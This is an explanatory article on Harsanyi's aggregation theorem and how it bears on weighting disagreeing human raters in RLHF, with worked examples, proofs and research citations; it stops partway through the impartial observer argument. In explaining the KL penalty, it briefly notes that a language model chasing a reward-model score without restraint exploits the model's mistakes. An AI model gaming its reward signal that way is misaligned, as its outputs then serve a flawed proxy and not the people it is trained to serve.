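# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and the weighting of human feedback in AI training

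## What are reward signals, expected utility and the Pareto principle?

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in welfare economics and moral philosophy about combining many people's preferences into a single ranking. The economist John Harsanyi published it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). In artificial intelligence, developers train language models on the judgments of many people, who often disagree, and some researchers cite the theorem as a reason for training on the sum or average of their rewards.

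Training on human feedback requires one score for each answer, even when the raters, the people whose judgments serve as training data, disagree. For example, someone asked a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer went through a numbered list of considerations in 356 words, and another concluded in 53 words that "it depends on the person". The raters split over which answer was better.

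The example comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which examined two collections of such comparisons. Raters' preferences diverged in 39% of the roughly 10,000 pairs of answers in MultiPref, which had four raters per pair, and in 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. Some of the disagreement came from errors, such as a rater missing a false statement, but most came from differences in taste: how long or technical an answer should be, whether to use headings, or which reading of a vague question to answer. People can also find the same answer both good and bad. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), an analysis of 5,475 ratings from 1,095 participants, found that 20.8% of the responses rated as emotionally aware were also rated as toxic.

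### From comparisons to a score

The standard method for training a model on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. Developers start with a language model that already answers questions instead of merely continuing a text, and then take three steps.

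1. They collect comparisons. The model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and a rater marks the preferred one.
2. They fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a function, usually a modified language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For InstructGPT the comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts.
3. They train the language model to write answers that score highly, and subtract a penalty for moving far from the model they started with.

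The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, given their scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. If three in four raters prefer the short necklace answer, and there is nothing else to fit, its score will be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1, because that gap corresponds to 75%.

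The formula would give the same gap if all four raters wavered and each would pick the short answer three times in four. It cannot distinguish one person's hesitation from a conflict between two people. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of one underlying truth. Many developers go further and keep only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting anything. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on the majority's choices predicted similar score gaps for pairs where raters disagreed and pairs where they agreed. The problem remained when the models were trained on every rater's label.

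The penalty in the third step exists because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a language model that chases the score without restraint will end up exploiting its mistakes. In symbols, developers maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where the first term is the average score of the answers, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers, $\pi$, has moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets how much that movement costs. The choice of $\beta$ matters a good deal for disagreement. At the ideal optimum, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model gives the two necklace answers equally often and the short one leads by ln 3. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the short answer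 three times as often as the long one, which mirrors the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049 to one. Real training never reaches this ideal exactly, but the arithmetic bears out a warning from Halpern and colleagues that policy training can magnify small errors in combining people's judgments.

Developers now use more than RLHF after a model's initial training. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, they reward correctness directly. Human preferences matter most for tasks where no such check exists. Lambert gives the example of two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish, and asks how anyone would say which is better.

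If raters disagreed only by mistake, combining their judgments would be a statistical problem that more data would solve. But when raters want different things, combining their judgments into a single score settles a conflict between them, and the training's designers have chosen a rule for settling it, knowingly or not. One old proposal is to add up what each person stands to gain. Harsanyi's argument for this rule starts from how people rank risky options.

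### Putting numbers on preferences

People usually choose between prospects (also called lotteries), which are probability distributions over possible outcomes, rather than between certain outcomes. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives the example of someone who thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is the prospect of staying dry for sure, and leaving it at home is the prospect of an even chance of getting wet or staying dry.

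Expected utility theory, the standard account of such choices, places four conditions on how a person ranks prospects:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the person ranks one above the other or ranks them equal.
- Transitivity: if a first prospect ranks at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, then the first ranks at least as high as the third.
- Independence: if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both leaves their order as it was.
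- Continuity: given a best, a middling and a worst prospect, some gamble between the best and the worst is better than the middling one for sure, and some other gamble between them is worse. This rules out an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however tiny, is worth running.

These rules are idealisations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, since a person may have no view about some pairs of options. Most decision theorists require only that the missing rankings could be filled in without breaking the other rules.

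In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets the four conditions ranks prospects as if they gave each outcome a number, called its VNM utility, and preferred the prospect with the higher expected utility. A prospect's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

A person's utilities can be worked out from their choices between gambles. If someone likes bananas best, strawberries second and coconuts least, we can set the utility of a banana at 1 and a coconut at 0. We then offer them a choice between a strawberry for sure and a gamble that yields either a banana or a coconut, and adjust the odds until they don't mind which they get. The probability of a banana at that point is the strawberry's utility, so it would be 0.5 if they were indifferent at a 50% chance of a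 banana, and 0.1 if they were indifferent at 10%.

We can use the same numbers to evaluate prospects the person has not been asked about. Suppose an apple is worth a 30% chance of a banana, so its utility is 0.3, and consider an even chance of a strawberry or an apple. The person is indifferent between the strawberry and a 50% chance of a banana, and between the apple and a 30% chance of one, so we can replace each fruit with its matching gamble. The result is a banana with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4 and a coconut otherwise. The utility of the mixed prospect is therefore 0.4, the average of 0.5 and 0.3. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress, there is little mystery in this, because the calculation only substitutes equally good prospects repeatedly and applies the ordinary laws of probability.

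Nothing in the procedure required the coconut to be 0 or the banana to be 1. Multiply every utility by 10 and add 20:

| Prospect | Original utility | Rescaled utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banana | 1 | 30 |
| Strawberry | 0.5 | 25 |
| Even chance of strawberry or apple | 0.4 | 24 |
| Apple | 0.3 | 23 |
| Coconut | 0 | 20 |

The order is the same, and the mixed prospect's utility is still the average of its two outcomes' utilities. The two columns describe the same preferences, as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings describe the same temperature. In general, if u represents someone's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, so the zero and the unit of a VNM utility are arbitrary.

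Rescaling does not change the ratios between differences in utility. On either scale, the step from strawberry to banana is two and a half times the step from apple to strawberry. Because the step up to a banana is larger than the step down to an apple, the person would rather take an even chance of a banana or an apple (expected utility 0.65) than keep the strawberry (0.5). VNM utilities therefore carry more information than a ranking. Whether they also measure how much good each fruit does the person is disputed.

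### From one person to many

The Pareto principle is the least controversial way to let individuals' rankings guide a collective one. In its simplest form, if everyone ranks one prospect at least as high as another, then so does society. "Society" here can stand for a government, an imaginary planner, or an AI system trained to serve a group. Stronger and weaker versions exist, and the proof of the theorem depends on which one is used. The principle expresses a kind of individualism, because it does not allow what Harsanyi called "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values" to override what every person prefers.

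The Pareto principle doesn't settle the necklace question, because Ann prefers the long answer and Bob prefers the short one. Adding their utilities doesn't settle it either, because the result depends on the unit used for each person's utility, which is arbitrary. Suppose Ann's utility is 0.6 higher for the long answer than for the short one, while Bob's is 0.4 higher for the short answer than for the long one. The sum favours the long answer. If we double all of Bob's utilities, his difference becomes 0.8 and the sum favours the short answer, although neither person's preferences have changed. Adding a constant to all of Bob's utilities would not change which answer the sum favours, because both totals would change by the same amount.

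Adding different people's utilities requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one person's gain is larger than, smaller than or equal to another's. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, introduces the idea with a concert ticket he cannot use. He wants to give it to a friend and asks which friend would enjoy the concert most, so he is comparing their gains. Adding utilities requires a common unit for these gains, but it does not require comparing levels, such as whether one friend is better off overall than another.

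Many economists have doubted that comparisons of utility between people mean anything, because nobody has direct access to another person's mind. Lionel Robbins made this argument most influentially in the 1930s. Harsanyi accepted that people often get these comparisons wrong, particularly across cultures, and conceded that he might never be able to tell whether admirers of esoteric abstract art really enjoyed it as much as they claimed. But he denied that the risk of error made the comparisons meaningless, and he thought philosophers had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of making them for ordinary goods and misfortunes.

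Utilitarianism needs these comparisons more than most moral theories do. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves separates the textbook version into three claims: well-being is pleasure, overall good is the sum of individuals' well-being, and people ought to produce the most good. Only the second claim matters here, which means that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains a larger sum of well-being.

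Utilitarians add up people's well-being, which needs a justification. Suppose two people could have well-being of 9 and 1, or of 5 each. A utilitarian is indifferent because the sums are equal. A prioritarian, who holds that a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is, prefers the equal split. Both views take account of everyone's well-being, and both favour any change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Choosing between them therefore takes a further argument, which the founders of utilitarianism did not provide. Jeremy Bentham told readers to "sum up the numbers expressive of the degrees of good tendency" of an act for each person affected, but Greaves finds no attempt in his work to justify summing in particular. John Stuart Mill was vaguer still, calling the general happiness "a good to the aggregate of all persons" without saying how to calculate it.

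In his 1955 paper, Harsanyi set out to supply the missing reason for adding utilities. He was teaching at the University of Queensland when it appeared, and later shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics for his work on game theory. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk count three arguments for adding in the paper. One, which he first published in 1953, is based on what a person would choose without knowing whose place in society they would occupy. The aggregation theorem doesn't need that thought experiment. It assumes only the Pareto principle and that the four conditions on ranking prospects hold for both each individual's ranking and society's. Social utility is then the VNM utility that represents society's ranking, just as each person's utility represents theirs.

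Harsanyi's theorem says that if society and every individual in it rank prospects by expected utility, and society follows the individuals wherever they all agree, then social utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant. Mongin (1994) writes this as $u = \sum_i a_i u_i + b$.

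## What does Harsanyi's theorem say, and how is it proved?

To state the theorem formally, take a finite set of outcomes and a society of $n$ people. As before, everyone ranks prospects by expected utility, person $i$ with VNM utility $u_i$ and society with social utility $u$. The theorem needs only one part of the Pareto principle:

*Pareto indifference.* If every person ranks two prospects equal, then society ranks them equal.

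*Harsanyi's aggregation theorem.* Under these assumptions there are weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a constant $b$ such that, for every outcome $x$,

$$u(x) = a_1 u_1(x) + \dots + a_n u_n(x) + b$$

The same equation holds for prospects, with expected utilities in place of utilities, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The constant in the equation does not affect any ranking.

The weights set the rates at which society trades one person's utility for another's. If Ann's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, society will accept a loss of 2 units of Ann's utility for any gain of more than 3 units of Bob's, whether Bob starts out far better off than Ann or far worse off. Any society that meets the theorem's assumptions trades utilities at fixed rates like this, even though the assumptions don't compare one person's utility with another's.

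Those rates apply only to one set of utilities. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, stress that Harsanyi's theorem takes the individual utilities and the social utility as given. If Bob's preferences changed, society could change everyone's weights and still satisfy every assumption.

### Which Pareto condition gives which weights

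Pareto indifference applies only where everyone is indifferent, so it allows a society to prefer outcomes that are worse for everyone. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, gives the example of a social utility equal to minus the sum of everyone's utilities, so that each person has a weight of −1. This society is indifferent whenever all its members are, so it satisfies Pareto indifference, but its social utility rises whenever everyone becomes worse off.

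Harsanyi used the indifference version in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that he also suggested a stronger one in a footnote. Stronger versions restrict the signs of the weights. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato collects the results for three of the four conditions below from the work of the economist John Weymark.

| Condition | What it requires of society | Weights |
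| --- | --- | --- |
| Pareto indifference | If everyone ranks p and q equal, so does society | Any sign |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone ranks p above q, so does society | Can be chosen non-negative, if there is some pair that everyone ranks strictly the same way |
| Pareto principle | If everyone ranks p at least as high as q, so does society | Can be chosen non-negative |
| Strong Pareto | The Pareto principle, and if someone also ranks p above q, society ranks p above q | Can be chosen positive |

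A weight of zero means that society ignores the person. Under strong Pareto, the weights can always be chosen so that none is zero. This is easiest to see when a change benefits Ann and nobody else gains or loses. Strong Pareto then requires society to approve the change, so her weight must be above zero.

Weymark examined the weak Pareto condition in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and the Weak Pareto Principle*. It applies only when everyone strictly prefers one prospect to another, but we can usually derive the Pareto principle from it. Suppose everyone prefers some prospect g to another prospect h, and everyone ranks p at least as high as q. If we mix a 1% chance of g into p and a 1% chance of h into q, everyone strictly prefers the mixture containing p, so society must prefer it too. This holds however small the chance is, so by continuity society must rank p at least as high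 as q. If there is no pair like g and h, for instance because Ann's and Bob's interests are exactly opposed, weak Pareto never applies, and society may rank prospects by something nobody cares about.

The words "can be chosen" matter when one person's utility depends on another's. Suppose Bob's utility is always minus Ann's, and social utility is −3 times Ann's. We could give Ann a weight of −3 and Bob a weight of 0, but weights of 1 for Ann and 4 for Bob describe the same society, since $u_A + 4u_B = u_A - 4u_A = -3u_A$. Coulhon and Mongin thought in 1989 that some dependent cases satisfied strong Pareto but had no set of positive weights. Later work on the signs of the weights, including De Meyer and Mongin's *A note on affine aggregation* (1995), showed otherwise, and Mongin and Pivato state without exception in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that positive weights can be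 selected under strong Pareto.

### A proof with two concert tickets

An example with two people and four outcomes shows the core of the theorem. Ann and Bob each either get a concert ticket or don't, and each cares only about their own ticket. Society's utility is 0 if neither gets one, 0.6 if only Ann does, and 0.4 if only Bob does. What must society's utility be if both do?

Compare two ways of using a fair coin:

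| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Ann's chance of a ticket | Bob's chance of a ticket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ticket | Ann only | Bob only | 50% | 50% |
| Both or neither | Both | Neither | 50% | 50% |

Ann and Bob each have a 50% chance of a ticket in either row, so both are indifferent between the rows. By Pareto indifference, society must be indifferent too. The expected social utility of the one-ticket coin is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. If $x$ is the social utility of both getting a ticket, the expected social utility of the both-or-neither coin is $0.5x$. The two must be equal, so $x$ = 1.0, which is 0.6 + 0.4.

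If we give each person a utility of 1 with a ticket and 0 without, then $u = 0.6u_A + 0.4u_B$ fits all four outcomes. Other starting values would give other weights, but the social utility of two tickets would still be the sum of the two separate values.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the same comparison, with fruit instead of tickets, and extend it to goods that people value to varying degrees. Suppose there are also back-row seats, and Ann thinks one is as good as a 70% chance of a proper ticket, while Bob thinks it is as good as a 30% chance.

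- Give Ann a back-row seat and Bob nothing. Both of them are indifferent between this and a 70% chance that Ann gets a proper ticket while Bob gets nothing either way. Its social utility is therefore 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.
- Give Bob a back-row seat and Ann nothing. By the same reasoning, the social utility is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.
- Put both of them in the back row. The coin comparison works as before, with back-row seats in place of tickets, and gives 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54.

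The answer is again 0.6 times Ann's utility plus 0.4 times Bob's. Pareto indifference lets us replace "both gain together" with "each gains separately, with the same probability". We then calculate expected utility by averaging the separate gains, which amounts to adding them.

An egalitarian might object to the first step because the one-ticket coin always leaves one person with a ticket and the other without, while the both-or-neither coin treats them equally. Under Pareto indifference, society can't count this difference unless Ann or Bob cares about it, so the objection is to that axiom rather than to the proof.

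### A proof for any finite number of outcomes

Hänni gives a short general proof, inspired by a 1992 proof by the economist Peter Hammond. With $m$ outcomes, we write a prospect $p$ as a list of $m$ probabilities and a utility $u$ as a list of $m$ values. The expected utility of $p$ is the dot product $u \cdot p$, which we get by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Two lists are perpendicular if their dot product is zero. Let $\mathbf{1}$ be the list of $m$ ones.

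1. Consider every list we can build by multiplying $\mathbf{1}, u_1, \dots, u_n$ by any numbers and adding the results. This collection is the span of those lists. We have to show that $u$ belongs to it, because then $u$ is a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant.
2. Split $u$ into $s + w$, where $s$ lies in the span and $w$ is perpendicular to everything in the span. We can always do this, just as we can always drop a perpendicular from a point to a plane.
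3. Start from the prospect $p$ that gives every outcome the same probability, $1/m$, and shift the probabilities a little in the direction $w$, to $q = p + \varepsilon w$. Since $w$ is perpendicular to $\mathbf{1}$, its entries add up to zero, so the probabilities in $q$ still add up to 1. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, none of them is negative.
4. Every person is indifferent between $p$ and $q$, because $u_i \cdot w = 0$ and so $u_i \cdot q = u_i \cdot p$.
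5. By Pareto indifference, society is indifferent as well, so $u \cdot w = 0$. But $u \cdot w = (s + w) \cdot w = w \cdot w$, which is the sum of the squares of the entries of $w$. It can only be zero if every entry is zero. So $w = 0$, and $u = s$ lies in the span.

The ticket example is a special case. With the outcomes in the order neither, Ann only, Bob only, both, we have $u_A = (0, 1, 0, 1)$ and $u_B = (0, 0, 1, 1)$. Up to scale, the only direction perpendicular to these two lists and to $\mathbf{1}$ is $(1, -1, -1, 1)$. Starting from a probability of 1/4 for each outcome, we move as far as possible in that direction and reach $(1/2, 0, 0, 1/2)$, the both-or-neither coin. Moving the opposite way takes us to $(0, 1/2, 1/2, 0)$, the one-ticket coin. A society that valued two tickets at 0.8 instead of 1.0 would rank the one-ticket coin higher, by 0.5 to 0.4, although neither Ann nor Bob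 prefers it.

Hänni proves the result on non-negative weights in a similar way, replacing the span with the smaller collection of lists formed by adding non-negative multiples of the individual utilities and any constant. If $u$ lay outside this collection, a flat boundary would separate $u$ from it. We could use that boundary to find a shift of probabilities that society ranks as a change for the worse but no person does, which the Pareto principle forbids. In *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem*, Border (1985) used a separating boundary to prove the basic theorem.

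Coulhon and Mongin's proof also covers infinitely many outcomes, and for two people we can draw it. We can plot each prospect as a point, with Ann's expected utility $u_A$ on the horizontal axis and Bob's $u_B$ on the vertical axis. Mixing two prospects gives a point on the straight line between them, so the points fill a region with no holes or dents. Ann and Bob are each indifferent between prospects at the same point, so by Pareto indifference those prospects have the same social utility. We can therefore picture social utility as a height above each point. Because society also ranks prospects by expected utility, the height changes at a constant rate along every straight line in the region. The surface is therefore flat, though possibly tilted, and its height is $a_A u_A + a_B u_B + b$, where the weights $a_A$ and $a_B$ are its slopes along the two axes.

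### What a non-linear rule costs

Someone who cares about equality may want a unit of utility to count for less when it goes to a person who already has a lot. Suppose a planner adds the square roots of people's utilities and maximises the expected total. The planner can give Ann and Bob 36 units of utility each, or toss a fair coin to decide who gets 100 and who gets 0.

| Prospect | Ann expects | Bob expects | Expected sum of square roots |
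| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (36, 36) for sure | 36 | 36 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Even chance of (100, 0) or (0, 100) | 50 | 50 | 10 |

The planner chooses 36 each, even though Ann and Bob both prefer the coin toss. These numbers are VNM utilities, so they already account for any dislike of risk Ann and Bob have.

The example would fail if 36 and 100 were sums of money. People whose VNM utility is the square root of their money prefer a certain 36 dollars (utility 6) to an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing (expected utility 5). Adding up the square roots of these people's money gives the weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem, with equal weights. A planner can favour an equal division of money, income or medical care on these grounds without breaking any of the assumptions.

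The planner could try to avoid the conflict by working out each person's expected utility first and taking square roots afterwards. The coin toss then scores $\sqrt{50} + \sqrt{50}$, or about 14.1, and beats the 12 for the equal division, as Ann and Bob wish. But then the planner does not rank prospects by expected utility. The outcomes (100, 0) and (0, 100) score 10 each, so the planner ranks both below (36, 36), yet ranks a coin toss between them above it. Whichever way the coin lands, the planner will then prefer the equal division to the result.

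Any rule that favours equal utilities over unequal ones with the same total has the same problem as the square-root rule. It will still favour the equal division after a small enough amount of utility is taken from each person. But a coin toss that gives each person an equal chance of the larger and the smaller share offers both of them higher expected utility than this reduced equal division, so the planner again goes against everyone's preference. Rules that favour unequal utilities fail in the opposite direction.

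*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to the design of AI. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that a powerful AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The post's author expects some readers to want a term for equality in such an AI's utility function, and advises them to give it up if it conflicts with the axioms, because the axioms are "extremely rudimentary" and the intuition behind the term is untrustworthy. The theorem only shows that they can't keep both the term and all the axioms if the two conflict. A reader more confident about equality than about the axioms could reject an axiom instead.

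### The gap in Harsanyi's own proof

Harsanyi's proof works much like the ticket example. For each person, he took a prospect that gives that person some level of utility and everyone else zero, and then mixed these prospects with equal probabilities. He did not say why such prospects should exist. They do exist with concert tickets, because we can give Ann a ticket without deciding anything about Bob. Many collective choices don't allow this kind of separation. For example, if Ann and Bob share an office, we can't set the thermostat to 18°C for her and 22°C for him.

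Michael Resnik drew attention to the problem in *A Restriction on a Theorem of Harsanyi* (1983) and offered an apparent counterexample. d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, call the missing assumption "independent prospects". It requires that for every individual there is a pair of prospects between which everyone else is indifferent but that individual is not. They trace the condition to Fishburn's *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1984).

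Independent prospects is a weaker condition than it may seem, because the pair can consist of gambles. Suppose the thermostat has three settings, and Ann likes the office cool while Bob likes it warm:

| Setting | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18°C | 1 | 0 |
| 20°C | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 22°C | 0 | 1 |

Ann and Bob always share a temperature, but a choice between two prospects can still matter only to Ann. One prospect is 20°C for sure, and the other is a gamble with an 80% chance of 22°C and a 20% chance of 18°C. Bob is indifferent because his expected utility is 0.8 either way, but Ann's is 0.8 with the sure 20°C and 0.2 with the gamble.

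But the condition sometimes fails. Suppose Carol, the mother of Ann and Bob, cares only about how well they fare, and equally about each, so her utility is the average of theirs. If Ann and Bob are both indifferent between two prospects, Carol must be too, so she can never be the only person who prefers one prospect to another.

The theorem still holds for this family. The general proof above starts from equal probabilities and moves them among existing outcomes, without using a prospect that singles anyone out. It works whether or not one person's utility depends on another's. Zoltan Domotor published a proof without the extra assumption in 1979, four years before Resnik's paper. Border, Coulhon and Mongin, and Hammond all found shorter proofs, while Fishburn's required a long argument by induction. According to Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, most early proofs relied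 unnecessarily on some condition of this kind.

Coulhon and Mongin also found a technical error in Harsanyi's 1977 version of the proof. He multiplied utilities by negative numbers, which is valid only after moving the zero point inside the range of utilities that society can reach. They fixed the proof by adding that step. Harsanyi's theorem was therefore true as he stated it in 1955, although his argument covered only some of the cases.

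### When the weights are not unique

Fishburn proved that, for given individual and social utilities, there is only one set of weights exactly when the independent prospects condition holds. Coulhon and Mongin showed that this condition is equivalent to requiring that no person's utility be a weighted sum of other people's utilities plus a constant. If we know only society's ranking and not its utility scale, we can still multiply all the weights by the same positive number without changing their ratios.

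Carol breaks the condition. Suppose $u = 0.6u_A + 0.4u_B$, which seems to leave her out. Since her utility is the average of her children's, we can write the same social utility in many ways:

| Ann's weight | Bob's weight | Carol's weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | −0.2 | 1.2 |

Every row gives the same number for every outcome, so even a complete record of society's choices would not be enough to tell whether Carol's weight is large or zero, or whether Bob's is negative. The same ambiguity arises when two people have identical preferences, because weights of 1 and 0 lead to the same choices as weights of one half each.

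Coulhon and Mongin considered keeping the largest possible group of people whose utilities are independent and giving everyone else a weight of zero. The weights within the group are then unique. But there is usually more than one such group, and here we could drop Carol, Bob or Ann, which gives the first, third and fourth rows of the table. They admit that this only reduces the arbitrariness. Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that Harsanyi did not identify the weights, and that later authors have added axioms to determine them.

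The theorem holds trivially when every possible social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant. This happens when there are few outcomes compared with the number of people. With $m$ outcomes, a utility is a list of $m$ numbers, and $m - 1$ people with independent utilities, together with the constant, are enough to produce every such list. No direction $w$ is then perpendicular to them all, so no two different prospects leave everyone indifferent, and Pareto indifference never applies.

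Because the thermostat has only three settings, any social utility can be written as a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities plus a constant. Suppose a building manager assigns social utility 1 to 18°C, 1 to 22°C and 0 to 20°C, the compromise that Ann and Bob both like. This fits the formula with a weight of −5/3 for each person and a constant of 8/3. But it violates the Pareto principle, because Ann and Bob both prefer 20°C for sure, with utility 0.8, to a coin toss between 18°C and 22°C, with expected utility 0.5, while the manager prefers the coin toss.

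Even strong Pareto rules nothing out if people disagree enough. Two more colleagues might join the office, one with tastes exactly opposite to Ann's and one with tastes exactly opposite to Bob's. No change in the prospects could then please anyone without displeasing someone else, so the manager could rank the settings in any order. Ann and Bob's dispute over the two necklace answers is a simpler case, because some pair of positive weights will produce whatever scores a designer gives the answers.

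The theorem becomes restrictive when there are many outcomes and they describe what happens to each person separately. If ten people can each get a ticket or miss out, there are 1,024 possible outcomes, and a planner who only has to follow expected utility theory could choose a social utility for each one. If each person cares only about their own ticket, a planner who must also satisfy Pareto indifference can choose only eleven numbers: ten weights and a constant.

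## What fixes the weights in the sum?

Two raters disagree about answers A and B. Rater 1's utilities are 1 for A and 0 for B, and rater 2's are 0 for A and 0.6 for B. A has the higher sum, 1 to 0.6. Doubling all of rater 2's utilities doesn't change any of rater 2's preferences, but it gives B the higher sum, 1.2 to 1.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help a developer choose between these sums. It guarantees that a society meeting its assumptions has weights, and a society that prefers A meets them just as well as one that prefers B. The weights summarise a ranking that society already has, and they depend on the units we happen to use for each person:

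| Rater 2's scale | Weights of raters 1 and 2 | Social utility of A | Social utility of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original (B = 0.6) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Doubled (B = 1.2) | 1 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Original (B = 0.6) | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Doubled (B = 1.2) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

The first two rows describe one society, which prefers A, and the last two describe another, which prefers B. Each society's weights are equal on one of rater 2's scales and unequal on the other. "Give everyone equal weight" therefore has no definite meaning until someone explains why one unit on rater 1's scale should match one unit on rater 2's.

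Utilitarians have traditionally wanted an unweighted sum or average. d'Aspremont and Mongin call this pure utilitarianism, and use "generalized utilitarianism" for a sum with any fixed positive weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that we can always turn a weighted sum into an unweighted one by building the weights into the units of each person's utility. This is harmless as notation, but Mongin objects to using it as an argument for pure utilitarianism. Rescaling each person's utility separately would be legitimate only if some axiom ensured that this left society's ranking unchanged, and Harsanyi has no such axiom. We also cannot just require the formula to treat everyone symmetrically, because it is derived from one given set of preferences and would be symmetrical only by "mere chance".

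The developer needs to know whether rater 1 loses more from B than rater 2 gains. There are several ways to answer this, and each adds an assumption to Harsanyi's.

### Comparing how well off people are

Suppose we can tell when Ann and Bob are equally well off, even if we can't put a number on their well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk then add the impartiality principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

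This is enough to fix the weights. Suppose severe pain is equally bad for Ann and Bob, and comfort is equally good for them. On our arbitrary initial scales, comfort is 1 unit above severe pain for Ann and 4 units above it for Bob. By impartiality, Ann in comfort and Bob in severe pain is as good as the reverse. Compared with both being in severe pain, the first outcome adds 1 times Ann's weight to the sum and the second adds 4 times Bob's, so Ann's weight must be four times Bob's. If we divide Bob's utilities by 4, the two scales match and the weights are equal.

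With a third level of well-being, there may be no weights that work. Suppose mild pain is as good for Ann as a 50% chance of comfort and a 50% chance of severe pain, while for Bob it is as good as a 70% chance of comfort and a 30% chance of severe pain. Mild pain is then 0.5 units above severe pain for Ann and 2.8 units above it for Bob. Swapping who has mild pain and who has severe pain should also make no difference, which requires Ann's weight to be 5.6 times Bob's. But the swap between comfort and severe pain requires it to be 4 times Bob's, so no weights satisfy both requirements.

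Impartiality and Harsanyi's assumptions are therefore compatible only if risk affects everyone's good in the same way. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit that this is hard to believe. They apply the theorem to how good a prospect is for each person, not to what people prefer, so they can allow Ann and Bob to have different tastes for risk. A developer who has only the raters' preferences can't apply the theorem this way.

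### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Harsanyi's 1953 argument, known as the impartial observer theorem, also leads to a weighted sum. It concerns someone who must choose between social outcomes with an equal chance of being each member of society. The argument has four steps.

1. The observer ranks positions, such as being Ann with a concert ticket or being Bob without one, and ranks gambles over positions by expected utility.
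2. When the observer imagines being Ann, the observer takes on her tastes as well as her circumstances, and so ranks prospects as she does. The same goes for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this the principle of acceptance.
3. Two VNM utilities that represent the same ranking can differ only in their zero and unit. The observer's utility for being Ann is therefore her own utility multiplied by some positive number, plus a constant.
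4. Each social outcome gives the observer an equal chance of every position in it, so its expected utility is the average over those positions.

We can try this with the tickets and back-row seats from the proof of the aggregation theorem. Ann thought a back-row seat was as good as a 70% chance of a proper ticket, and Bob thought it was as good as a 30% chance. Suppose the observer gives these utilities to the positions:

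| Position | No ticket | Back-row seat | Proper ticket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Being Ann | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| Being Bob | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

The observer chooses the numbers for "no ticket" and "proper ticket". Acceptance then dictates the back-row numbers, because 0.72 is 70% of the way from 0.3 to 0.9, and 0.3 is 30% of the way from 0 to 1. If Ann's and Bob's own utilities run from 0 without a ticket to 1 with one, the observer's expected utility for any outcome is

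$$0.5(0.3 + 0.6u_A) + 0.5u_B = 0.15 + 0.3u_A + 0.5u_B$$

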